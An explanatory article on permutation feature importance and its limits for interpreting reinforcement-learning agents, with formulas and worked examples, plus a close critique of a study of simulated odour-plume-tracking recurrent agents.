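# Permutation importance for explaining a learned agent's actions, and its limits

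## Agents, action classifiers and the question being asked

Permutation importance measures how much a predictive model depends on one of its inputs. An analyst shuffles that input's values across the examples, so that they no longer match the rest of each example, and checks how far the model's accuracy falls. Researchers also apply the method to agents, such as simulated robots and game players, by training a second model to predict the agent's actions and then shuffling that model's inputs. They offer the resulting ranking of features as an explanation of the agent's behaviour. How much it explains is open to doubt, because they shuffle only the second model's data and do not run the agent again.

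### The agent

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. In Murphy's (2024) *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent holds an internal state, and a rule called the policy turns that state into an action. The environment then sends back a new observation, which the agent uses to update its state. A policy can be a simple lookup table, but in the agents discussed here it is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training.

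During training, the agent also receives a reward at each step, a number assigned by the designer's scoring rule, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total. A designer might give a large reward for reaching a target and subtract a little for every second on the way. The reward determines which behaviour scores well but not how the network produces it, so two networks trained on the same reward can produce the same left turn through different calculations.

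Often the current observation is not enough to act on. A single photograph of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. One remedy is to feed the policy its last few observations together, though as Murphy points out this misses anything further back. A recurrent network goes further by carrying a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next. If x_t is the observation at step t and h_t the hidden state, the update is

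h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t).

*Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest version for its agents, F(h_{t−1}, x_t) = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b). W_h and W_x are tables of weights that multiply the old state and the new observation, b is a constant, and the tanh function squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Further layers then turn h_t into an action. Since h_{t−1} was computed in the same way from h_{t−2} and x_{t−1}, and so on back to the start, the action can depend on much earlier observations.

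A recurrent agent's hidden state will usually contain information about past inputs, whether or not that information was useful in training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. These agents could still recall inputs over hundreds of steps, and they matched fully trained agents on most tasks and did modestly worse on a few. So being able to decode elapsed time, for example, from a hidden state does not show that training put it there or that any action depends on it.

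### The action classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts examples into classes, as a spam filter sorts email. An action classifier is a model, separate from the agent, that is trained on recorded behaviour to predict which action the agent took. Each example is one time step, and its class is the action taken at that step. If actions are continuous, such as a turning angle, the analyst first divides their range into a few bins.

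The analyst chooses the classifier's inputs, called features. A sensory feature is one that the agent itself receives at that time step, such as a wind reading. An internal feature is meant to represent something the agent stores or computes. The analyst may read it from the hidden state or calculate it from the recording without looking inside the network. For example, the analyst can calculate the time since an event last happened by subtracting the event's recorded time from the current time.

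Accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier gets right, and it means little on the examples used for training. *Cross-validation*, part of the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, explains that a model that repeated the labels it had already seen would score perfectly on those examples but predict nothing useful on new data. Analysts therefore hold out part of the data as a test set. With agents, they should hold out whole episodes (complete runs of the task) rather than scattered time steps, because neighbouring steps in a run are nearly identical. The guide makes the same point about medical data with several samples from each patient.

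Test accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, usually the majority-class baseline, which ignores the features and always predicts the most common class. In scikit-learn's *DummyClassifier* example, the four labels are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so always predicting 1 scores 75%. If an agent flies straight ahead three quarters of the time, an action classifier with 75% accuracy may have learned nothing from the features.

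Many kinds of model can serve as the action classifier, and a common choice is the random forest, which *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines as a collection of decision trees that each cast one vote for a class. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features ("is the reading below 19?") that leads to an answer. A large tree tends to fit noise in its training data. Each tree in the forest is therefore trained on its own random resample of the examples and can test only a small random subset of the features at each branch. The trees then make different mistakes, which the vote partly cancels. On a letter-recognition task with 26 classes, the individual trees in Breiman's forest were wrong on 19.8% of cases and the forest as a whole on 3.5%.

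With these pieces the whole procedure fits in five steps:

1. Run the trained agent many times and record its observations, its actions and perhaps its hidden state.
2. Choose the features and compute their value at every time step.
3. Train the classifier on some of the episodes, and compare its accuracy on the others with the baseline.
4. Shuffle one feature at a time, leaving the classifier as it is, and note the fall in accuracy.
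5. Rank the features by the size of the fall.

Singh and colleagues took these steps with their odour-tracking agents. Other studies use a different second model. For example, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) fits logical rules to agents' behaviour, then permutes features to find which ones the rules depend on to approximate the policy.

### Why take the detour

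*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) calls policy networks black boxes, even though an analyst with a copy of the network can print every weight and replay every step. The main difficulty is that the units of a hidden state have no names. If she swaps units 12 and 40, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the agent behaves exactly as before, so being "unit 12" has no meaning that carries over to another network. A feature such as "time since the last event" means the same thing for every agent, and a reader can judge whether it should matter.

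Other methods examine the policy directly. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes one from 2018, in which Greydanus and colleagues altered parts of the screen in Atari games and observed how the agent's policy changed. The results concern patches of pixels, however, and the survey lists as a limitation that such methods often explain low-level features rather than the higher-level decision. The action classifier lets the analyst use her own concepts, but it adds a second opaque model, because a forest of many trees is also hard to interpret. Breiman himself called it a "black box" and proposed measures of variable importance as a first step toward understanding it.

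The analysis is also attractive because it needs only a behavioural record, so it works on animals too. Singh and colleagues note that collecting substantial neural data from small insects in free flight is still not feasible, but their flight paths can be filmed. *Fly navigational responses exploit plume-specific odor motion and gradient cues* used logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features, to relate flies' turns to odour concentration gradients and odour motion. The researchers then ran the same analysis on simulated agents that turned according to a rule the researchers had written, a fixed combination of the two cues averaged over time. The regression still gave gradients more weight in a smooth plume than in a complex one, and motion more weight in the complex plume. From the weights alone, the researchers could easily have concluded that the agents switched strategy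 between plumes. The agents' rule had not changed, and the weights described the classifier fitted in a particular environment.

### Reliance, information and use

Two quantities are correlated when one tends to rise, or tends to fall, as the other rises. Statistical dependence is broader and holds whenever knowing the value of one quantity changes the probabilities for the other. For example, a number drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1 has zero correlation with its square, even though it determines the square exactly. An intervention is a deliberate change to a variable, as opposed to observing it vary.

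Suppose a heating controller is trained to keep a room comfortable at low cost. Every minute, it receives only the indoor temperature and switches the heater on or off. It has no memory, and it has learned to turn the heater on below 19°C and off otherwise. An analyst who does not know this policy records two features for each of 1,000 minutes, the indoor temperature and whether it was day or night. The heater was on in 450 of the 500 night minutes and 100 of the 500 day minutes.

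*Does the classifier rely on the feature?* For day-or-night, the answer depends on which classifier the analyst has. One that tests whether the temperature is below 19°C is right every time, and shuffling the day-or-night column doesn't change its accuracy. Another, trained without the temperature, predicts "on" at night and "off" by day. It is right in 850 minutes out of 1,000, and shuffling the column lowers that to about 500. For a random forest given both features, the drop would probably be between these two, because some of its trees would have only day-or-night available at their first split. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* warns that the score reflects how important a feature is "for a particular model", not the feature's intrinsic predictive value.

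*Does the feature carry information about the action?* The answer depends on the statistical dependence between feature and action in the recorded behaviour, not on the classifier. With no features, the best guess is "on", which is right 55% of the time. Day-or-night alone raises that to 85%, so it carries a good deal of information. However, it adds nothing if the temperature is already known, so the information a feature adds depends on which other features are known. It also depends on the surroundings. In a cellar that stays equally cold around the clock, day-or-night would not help predict the same controller's actions.

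Many features that help a classifier identify an action have no plausible role in the decision to take it. In *Temporal and Autoregressive Features for Cattle Behavior Classification*, classifiers recognise behaviour from accelerometer readings, and a permutation check ranks the animal's previous behaviour among the top two features for every model. That feature is useful for labelling the data, but its importance doesn't show that a cow decides what to do by consulting a record of her previous behaviour.

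*Does the policy use the feature?* A policy causally uses a variable if changing that variable, inside the policy or at its input, changes the action while the rest stays fixed. If day changes to night but the thermometer is held at 21°C, the heater stays off. If someone warms the thermometer by hand on a cold night, the heater turns off at once. The controller therefore uses the temperature and does not use day-or-night, however well day-or-night predicts its actions.

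Anyone can check the answer for the heating controller against its rule, but a trained network has no written rule, so the five steps give the analyst only a list of falls in accuracy. For that reason, some researchers have also tested the agent itself. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) trained a forest of 100 trees to predict a game-playing agent's actions, looked for the change to the game state that most altered the forest's prediction, and then tested whether the agent's action also changed, as it should if the agent used the same features as the forest.

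It is harder to tell what a policy causally uses when the policy has memory. If the heating controller had a hidden state, that state might come to hold a running record of the temperature from which one could work out the hour. Setting the wall clock forward would still do nothing, but altering the part of the hidden state that holds this record might well switch the heater. In that case the policy does use something like the time of day, although no sensor supplied it. The analyst's day-or-night column is a label she added afterwards, and shuffling it changes neither the clock nor the hidden state.

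## How a permutation score is computed

The computation starts from an action classifier that has finished training and a table of test data, with one row per time step and one column per feature. The procedure in scikit-learn's guide runs as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the test data, and call it s.
2. Shuffle column j. Every value stays in the table but moves to a random row, while the other columns and the recorded actions stay where they are.
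3. Measure the accuracy on the altered table.
4. Put the column back in order, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles until there are K altered accuracies, s_{j,1} to s_{j,K}.
5. Subtract their average from s.

The result is the permutation importance of feature j:

I_j = s − (1/K) Σ_k s_{j,k}

The method is cheap because it needs no retraining. Ten features with 30 shuffles each take 300 passes through the test data.

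### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a memory M that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and its policy always takes the action equal to M. It also has a sensor S that agrees with M 90% of the time. A typical 1,000 time steps look like this:

| M | S | Action | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 450 |

An action classifier that reads M and outputs the same number is right on every row, so s = 1.0. Shuffling M gives each row the M from a random row, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the action was. About 250 of the 500 rows with action 1 now have M = 1, so the classifier gets those right, and it likewise gets about half of the rows with action 0 right. Accuracy falls to about 0.5, so M scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.50. The classifier ignores S, so shuffling S changes no prediction and S scores exactly 0, even though S alone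 would predict the action 90% of the time.

### What the average estimates

With enough data, shuffling a column amounts to drawing new values from the feature's marginal distribution, meaning the distribution of its values over all time steps, regardless of the other features. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write the score in terms of a loss L, a penalty for bad predictions. For accuracy, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If f is the classifier, Y the action, X all the features and X_{−j} all of them except j, the expected score is

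I_j = ∫ E[L(Y, f(x, X_{−j}))] p_j(x) dx − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here p_j is the marginal distribution of feature j, and E is the average over time steps. In the first term, every possible value x is substituted for feature j at every time step and weighted by how common x is. For a feature with two values, the integral is a sum. For M, the value 0 has weight 0.5 and is wrong whenever the action was 1, which is half the time, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5. The value 1 contributes the same amount, so the first term is 0.5. The second term is 0.

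The replacement value is independent of the action, as intended, but also of the other features, which causes trouble when features are correlated.

For a linear model f fitted by least squares and scored by squared error, the expected permutation score of feature x_j is 2β_j²Var(x_j), where β_j is the feature's coefficient. A feature with three times the coefficient of another and the same variance therefore scores nine times as high. To derive the formula, note that replacing x_j with x̃_j shifts the prediction by β_j(x̃_j − x_j). On the training data the model's errors are uncorrelated with x_j, so the squared error rises on average by β_j² times the mean of (x̃_j − x_j)², which is twice the variance when x_j and x̃_j are independent draws. Hooker and Mentch (2019) state this result as a sum over the data in *Please Stop Permuting Features*.

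The shuffles estimate the quantity that the integral defines. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) recommends treating the definition, the estimation and the estimate's statistical guarantees as three separate steps. Much of the literature starts from a procedure instead of a definition, as permutation importance did.

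### From Breiman's forests to any model

Breiman devised the measure for random forests. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data that leaves out about 37% of the examples, so these "out-of-bag" examples can serve as its test data. Breiman shuffled one feature's values among each tree's out-of-bag examples and recorded the class the tree then assigned to each example. He classified each example by a majority vote of the trees that had not trained on it, and reported the percentage increase in the forest's error rate compared with the rate before shuffling.

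One of his data sets holds the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and the forest predicts each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest given only that vote was wrong on 4.3% of test cases, about the same as with all 16.

Later forest software often computes the rise in error for each tree and averages the results. Some programs then divide the average by its standard error. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) advises against this scaled version because it grows with the number of trees, so an analyst could raise every score just by growing a larger forest.

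The measure does not need a forest. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs of the whole model instead of those of each tree, so any model will do. They call their version model reliance and define it as a ratio:

MR = e_switch / e_orig

The denominator e_orig is the model's ordinary expected loss. The numerator e_switch is its expected loss when the feature's value comes from one randomly chosen example and the other features and the outcome come from another. A ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on it.

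To estimate e_switch, Fisher and colleagues combine each example's value of the feature with the rest of every other example, which makes n(n − 1) combinations. For 10,000 time steps, that is almost 100 million predictions. When that is too many, they split the data into halves and swap the feature between them, which takes only n predictions. Breiman's single shuffle is a random sample from the same combinations, except that on average it leaves one row in its original place. This makes the expected score too low by a fraction 1/n, which hardly matters in a large test set.

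### Choices that change the number

The same classifier can get different permutation scores depending on whether the shuffling is done on training data or held-out data. A classifier may have used a worthless feature to memorise its training examples, and shuffling that feature then lowers its accuracy on those examples. Ewald and colleagues recommend test data for this reason, citing an experiment in which pure noise features looked important on training data. Fisher and colleagues prove that the same data can be used for both training and scoring if the class of models is restricted enough for the sample size. A forest of deep trees is very flexible, so held-out episodes are the safer choice.

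Random-forest software also offers impurity importance, a different measure that adds up how well a feature's splits separated the training examples. According to scikit-learn's guide, impurity importance favours features with many distinct values, so it could favour "time since the last event" over a sensor that is only on or off. In an example from DataScience+'s *Random forest variable importance in R*, impurity importance ranked a column of noise second in all eight reruns. Permutation importance scored all four noise columns below zero. A chart labelled only "feature importance" could show either measure.

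The score also depends on the performance measure. Accuracy measures only whether the classifier's top choice is correct. If there are two actions and shuffling lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy does not change. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and his collaborator Cutler abandoned the error rate in 2003 because it was too volatile when there are many features. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

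Log loss also reflects such shifts, but it depends heavily on how confident the classifier is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the action taken. Suppose the classifier in the worked example gives its chosen action a probability of 0.99. Shuffling M then raises the average log loss by 2.30. At 0.9999 the rise is 4.61, although every prediction is the same and the accuracy score is still 0.50. If the classifier gives its choice a probability of 1, a single wrong answer makes the loss infinite. This happens in one of Ewald and colleagues' examples.

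Ratios and differences rank the features of one classifier in the same order, since the features all share the same starting loss, but switching between them can reverse a comparison between classifiers. If shuffling raises one classifier's error from 1% to 10% and another's from 20% to 40%, the first has the larger ratio (10 against 2) and the second has the larger difference (20 points against 9). Breiman's tripled error started from roughly 4%, so it is a loss of only about 9 points of accuracy. For the classifier that reads M, the ratio is undefined because the original error is 0.

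Agents often repeat one action most of the time, which lowers permutation scores based on accuracy. Suppose an agent turns in 5% of time steps, exactly when its memory equals 1, and goes straight when its memory equals 0. A classifier that reads this memory predicts every action correctly. After a shuffle, it is still right for the 0.95 × 0.95 of rows where a "straight" row receives a 0 and the 0.05 × 0.05 where a "turn" row receives a 1. Accuracy falls only from 1.0 to 0.905, so the feature scores 0.095 although every prediction depends on it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The scikit-learn guide says the choice of measure can be critical when classes are imbalanced.

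An analyst can also shuffle several columns as a group, keeping each row's values in them together. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) defines the score for any such group. Group shuffling makes sense for the two components of a wind reading, which mean little separately. A group's score need not equal the sum of its features' individual scores. Suppose an action depends on two independent coin flips and is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. Shuffling either coin or both lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy from 1 to 0.5, so each coin scores 0.50 and so does the pair. Neither coin alone helps predict the action, and Ewald and colleagues use the same construction to show that a feature can have a positive score while carrying no information about the outcome by itself.

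Finally, the score depends on which rows can exchange values. *FORTE* (2026), a framework for testing the features of recommender systems, shuffles only within batches of data. If each batch held a single episode, a feature that stays constant during an episode, such as a fixed wind speed, would score 0 even if the classifier depended on it.

### Scores below zero

A score is negative when the classifier does better on shuffled data, usually by chance. The classifier may have learned a slight accidental pattern in a noise feature, and removing that pattern helps about as often as it hurts. To judge whether a small positive score is also noise, an analyst can use PIMP, a method Ewald and colleagues describe. The analyst shuffles the actions instead of a feature, trains a new classifier on them and computes the importance scores. Repeating this many times shows how large a score can get when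 no feature is related to the action. With 20 features and a 5% threshold, about one feature would pass by luck, so the analyst should also correct for the number of tests.

A large negative score means that the classifier has the relationship backwards. Suppose a classifier learned to output S from recordings in which S matched the action 90% of the time, but a fault inverted the sensor in the test recordings. The classifier's accuracy on the test recordings is 0.1, and shuffling S raises it to 0.5, so S scores −0.40. In the ratio form, a negative score corresponds to a value below 1. Fisher and colleagues point out that when this happens, there is often another model that predicts at least as well without relying on the feature.

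### What the error bar leaves out

Published scores often come with a plus-or-minus figure from the K shuffles. In scikit-learn's example, a regression model predicts the progression of diabetes, and its top feature scores 0.204 ± 0.050 over 30 shuffles. The 0.050 is the standard deviation of the 30 individual scores. The 0.204 is their average, and its standard error is only 0.050/√30, or about 0.009.

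Averaging over more shuffles can make this error arbitrarily small, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of shuffles. In the worked example, with 1,000 test rows, one shuffle gives M a score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the average of 100 shuffles has a standard error of 0.0016. S scores 0 on every shuffle. But all of these shuffles use the same classifier, episodes and agent.

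New episodes would give somewhat different scores. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) compares the two sources and finds that the choice of evaluation examples adds more variance than the shuffling does. For a fixed model, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, estimate the variance of a score from the n test rows as

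V = Σ_i (d_i − I_j)² / (n(n − 1))

where d_i is the average increase in loss on row i. The formula treats the rows as independent, which the time steps of an agent are not. Twenty episodes of 500 steps make 10,000 rows but contain far less independent evidence than that. A more cautious analyst would average d within each episode and apply the formula to the 20 averages.

Retraining the classifier changes the scores again. To capture this, Molnar and colleagues refit the model on m random resamples, score each fit on the data left out of its resample, and average the results. The resamples overlap, so the scores vary less than they would with fresh data. Their formula compensates with a correction c, the size of the test set divided by that of the training set:

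V = (1/m + c) × (variance of the m scores)

With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data, 1/m is 0.07 and c is 0.58, so the correction makes the interval about three times as wide. Without it, the interval is too narrow. In simulations with random forests and 1,000 data points, 95% intervals contained the true average score only 38% to 42% of the time without the correction and 86% to 90% with it. For linear models, even the corrected intervals contained the true average only 59% to 68% of the time. Molnar and colleagues suggest about 15 refits, since many more would narrow the interval without adding information.

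Refitting can also change the ranking. Molnar and colleagues used a random forest to predict heart disease in 918 patients, and scored the features with a variant that replaces each feature's values with new ones consistent with the other features. One forest ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram near the top. When the scores were averaged over 15 refits, sex and an exercise measurement replaced them behind the two leading features. The intervals for all but two of the scores included zero.

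A camera recording a fly can also lose sight of it, which leaves gaps in the data. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, removed 40% of the values from a wine-quality data set and replaced them with column averages. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the top feature, came out far too low. In their simulations, filling each gap once also made the intervals too narrow, and filling it several times with different plausible values mostly corrected this.

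These intervals concern a single agent. Suppose a second agent, trained on the same task from a different random start, takes the same action as the first in 90% of time steps but acts on S instead of M. A perfect classifier of its actions uses S, so S scores 0.50 and M scores 0. More shuffles, new episodes or refits with the first agent would not have revealed this. To find out whether a ranking holds generally for agents trained on the task, the analyst has to train several, repeat the whole analysis for each and report how much the scores differ.

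## The odour-tracking agents: classifier, features and scores

Flying insects find food and mates by following odours upwind. Moving air breaks an odour into patches, so the insect smells it only in bursts and has to choose where to fly between them. Singh and colleagues trained simulated agents on this task and analysed them with an action classifier and permutation importance. Because the task requires memory, they had to account for what an agent remembers as well as what it senses.

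### The simulated plume

The simulation is a flat arena of 12 by 10 metres. A source releases about 100 puffs of odour per second at random moments. A wind of 0.5 metres per second carries the puffs away, and small random shifts push them sideways. Each puff starts with a radius of 1 centimetre and grows by 1 centimetre per second. Its concentration is inversely proportional to the cube of the radius. After ten seconds a puff has drifted 5 metres and its concentration is 1/1,331 of the starting value.

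Singh and colleagues tested the agents in four conditions. In the "constant" condition the wind never changes direction, and in "switch-once" it turns by 45° during the episode. In "switch-many" it turns about every three seconds, by up to 60° each time. The "sparse" condition has constant wind but only 40% as many puffs. After the wind turns, the puffs already in the air no longer line up with it, so the plume bends and an agent flying straight upwind can leave the plume.

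### The agents

An agent acts 25 times per second. At each step it receives the odour concentration at its location and two components of the wind, w_x and w_y, measured relative to the direction it is facing. It has no vision and no compass. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) give the wind readings a range of ±3.0 metres per second in an earlier version of the study, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*. That limit equals the wind speed plus the agent's top speed, so the sensor apparently measures air moving past the agent, which would make its reading depend partly on the agent's own motion.

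The three numbers enter a recurrent layer of 64 units, whose values are the hidden state. Two smaller networks receive that state. The actor outputs the action, and the critic, which is used only in training, estimates future reward. Each action is a turn of up to 45° per step in either direction and a forward speed of up to 2.5 metres per second.

An agent earns 100 points for coming within 20 centimetres of the source and loses 10 for straying more than 2 metres from the plume. It also receives a small penalty at every step and a small reward for getting closer to the source. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, or 12 seconds. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, the first million in constant wind.

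Singh and colleagues trained 14 such networks from different random starting weights. They tested each from 240 starting conditions per wind condition and analysed only the five that reached the source most often. Performance varied notably between agents, and the other nine may have relied on different information, so a pattern found in "all five agents" may not hold for all 14.

The five agents' flight falls into three modes. While whiffs of odour arrive less than half a second apart, an agent is "tracking": it flies up the plume or weaves in and out along its edge. After about half a second without odour, it is "recovering" and makes large movements, usually across the wind. After a longer gap, it is "lost" and flies in spirals or oscillates. The researchers chose the threshold for "lost" by looking at the flight paths, and it ranges from 1.0 to 1.52 seconds depending on the agent. Since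 the modes depend on the time since the agent last detected odour, that time would be an obvious feature for a classifier.

### The four calculated features

To find out what the agents remember, Singh and colleagues first looked at the hidden state. They reduced its 64 numbers to principal components, which are the weighted combinations of units that capture the most variation. The first five to eight components accounted for 90% of the variance. The researchers plotted the activity along the leading components and coloured each point by the value of a candidate variable. Four variables showed a visible pattern:

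- **Head direction** is the way the agent is pointing relative to the ground.
- **Time since last odour** is the number of steps since the agent last encountered the plume.
- **Average concentration** is a moving average of the odour readings that gives recent ones more weight.
- **Average encounters** is the same kind of average applied to a signal that is 1 on the first step of each whiff and 0 otherwise. A whiff lasting ten steps counts once.

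All four features draw on earlier research. Insect brains contain a circuit that tracks head direction. Biologists have proposed that an internal clock, started by the loss of odour, controls how moths change their flight. Demir and colleagues found that average encounters determine how likely walking flies are to turn or stop. Theoretical work on recurrent networks suggested averaging the concentration.

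A moving average of this kind follows the rule

m_t = (1 − α) m_{t−1} + α c_t

where c_t is the new reading and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gets. A longer averaging window corresponds to a smaller α. The table below shows the calculation for an invented whiff lasting two steps, with α = 0.2 for concentration and 0.04 for encounters. The agent is near the plume for the first time, so both averages start at 0.

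| Step | Odour reading | Time since last odour | Average concentration | Encounter signal | Average encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.3 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.034 |

The analyst can fill in every column from the odour readings alone, so the columns depend on one another. From step 3 onwards, for example, the time since last odour rises while both averages fall.

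The averages need a window length, and Singh and colleagues let the hidden state determine it. For each agent they tried many lengths, fitted a linear regression between the neural activity and the resulting average, and kept the length with the highest R², the share of variance that a regression explains. The best windows were:

| Agent | Concentration window (steps) | R² | Encounter window (steps) | R² |
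|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.91 | 62 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.86 | 44 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.92 | 46 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 40 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.91 | 44 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 8.8 | 0.90 | 47.2 | 0.59 |

Each mean in the last row is the average of the five values above it. The means for concentration differ from those in the paper's text, which gives an average window of 7 steps and an average R² of 0.91. The difference is small, since 7 steps last 0.28 seconds and the table's 8.8 steps last 0.35. For encounters, the text gives 47 steps and an R² of 0.59, which agree with the table.

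The high R² values suggest that Singh and colleagues predicted the average from the 64 units, although they describe the fit as regressing neural activity onto the average, which would normally mean the reverse. A single variable cannot explain more of the units' total variance than the first principal component does, and it took at least five components to reach 90%. On this reading, a weighted sum of the units reproduces the average concentration closely but leaves about two fifths of the variance in average encounters unexplained.

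This procedure finds the window that best matches the hidden state, which is not necessarily the one that best predicts actions. It also makes "average encounters" a somewhat different feature for each agent, because the window is 40 steps in agent 4 and 62 in agent 1. Head direction and time since last odour had no window to choose, and the evidence that the network represents them is the coloured plots. Singh (2021) calls this "visual evidence" in an earlier account of the analysis, part of the dissertation *Machine Learning methods to enable Naturalistic Neuroscience and Neuroengineering*.

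### What the classifier receives

The action classifier gets seven features: the three sensor readings and the four calculated variables. It does not get the 64-number hidden state, although that is the actor's only input. The hidden state influenced only the analysts' choice of variables and the length of the averaging windows.

The analysts therefore calculated the four internal features from the recorded flight. Head direction comes from the simulator's record of the agent's orientation and is exact, whereas the network can only estimate it from its past turns and wind readings. Likewise, the classifier gets the true average of encounters even for agent 4, whose hidden state explains only about half of that average's variance. If two agents flew identical paths but stored different information, the classifier's table would be the same for both, apart from any difference in the windows.

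### Turning flight into six classes

The agents' turns and speeds are continuous, so Singh and colleagues divided the range of turns evenly into three bins (left, centre and right) and the range of speeds into two (slow and fast). Combining the bins gives six classes, such as "left and fast".

The agent can turn up to 45° either way per step, so dividing this range into three equal bins puts every turn between 15° left and 15° right in "centre". An agent that turns 10° left at every step flies a full circle in 36 steps, about a second and a half, with every step labelled "centre". Suppose w_y controls only steering corrections of less than 15°. Those corrections could guide the agent all the way up the plume, and w_y could still score close to 0, because shuffling it would hardly change the predicted class.

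The labels exaggerate differences between turns near a class boundary. Turns of 14° and 16° fall into different classes, and confusing them counts as much as predicting a sharp left turn when the agent turned sharply right. Some of the classifier's errors are probably harmless confusions between similar turns.

The speed bins lose less information, because the trained agents mostly fly either at top speed or very slowly, as Singh and colleagues report in the preprint. A cut at half speed therefore separates two real groups. However, because each class combines a turn with a speed, the accuracy doesn't show whether a feature helps to predict the turn or the speed. Separate classifiers for turns and speeds would have shown this.

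### Training and accuracy

Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the episodes to the training set and the other 20% to the test set. Their classifier was a random forest, and they chose the number of trees, between 10 and 50, by running 20 random trials with threefold cross-validation. This method trains on two thirds of the training data and checks on the remaining third, in rotation. They then trained a forest with the best setting on the whole training set.

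The paper says that the classifier predicts actions "over successful trajectories", but also that the training and test sets are balanced across episode outcomes, which would be meaningless if every episode had succeeded. The preprint and the dissertation do the same. According to the preprint, the evaluation subset for this part of the study held up to 60 successful and 60 unsuccessful episodes for each of three wind conditions. That makes at most 360 episodes per agent, with 72 in the test set. If the classifier used only the successful episodes, the maximum is 180, with 36 in the test set.

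The scores could depend on which description is right. An agent that never finds the source probably spends more of its time lost and goes longer without detecting the odour. Including such episodes would widen the range of the time since last odour and probably make that feature more useful for distinguishing kinds of flight.

Singh and colleagues compared the test-set accuracies of the classifier with all seven features, a classifier with only the three sensor readings, and the majority-class baseline. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of the sensor-only classifier's errors that adding the four internal features removes.

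| Agent | All seven features | Sensor readings only | Commonest class | Gain from internal features | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 38% |

The full classifier beats the baseline by 26 to 51 percentage points, so it has learned something about every agent. The current sensor readings alone predict nearly three quarters of the actions for agents 1 and 5, but for agent 4 they are only 9 points better than always guessing the most common class.

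The internal features add between 10 and 18 points. Agents 2 and 4 gain the most, but they also had the most errors left to remove, and the share of errors removed is similar for all five agents. The larger gains therefore do not show that agents 2 and 4 depend more on memory. The gains show that the four features together carry information about the action that the current readings lack, but not that the policy uses them. The researchers added all four at once, so the comparison does not show which of them contributed.

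The classifier still gets 16% to 33% of the time steps wrong. For agent 2, the importance scores describe a classifier that is wrong on one step in three. Besides the bin boundaries, the errors may come from information the agent remembers that none of the seven features captures.

### The rankings

For the importance scores, Singh and colleagues shuffled each feature 30 times. They don't say whether they shuffled the training episodes or the test episodes, which can matter with a forest. They show the scores as box plots and describe the order in words:

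- Time since last odour is one of the two most important features in all five agents, with a score close to that of w_x.
- Both moving averages score far higher than the current odour reading in all five agents.
- Average concentration scores higher than average encounters in four of the five.
- Head direction falls between the two averages in four of the five.

They add that the scores of the four internal features lie within the range of the sensor readings' scores. Taken literally, this means that a sensor reading scores highest in every agent and time since last odour always comes second. The current odour reading would score lowest, although it is the only information about odour that the agent receives.

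The odour sensor can still be important to the agent despite that low score. Three of the other features are calculated from the sensor's past readings, and average concentration also includes the current one. When the analyst shuffles the column of current readings, those three columns keep their correct values, so the classifier can still get most of the necessary information from them.

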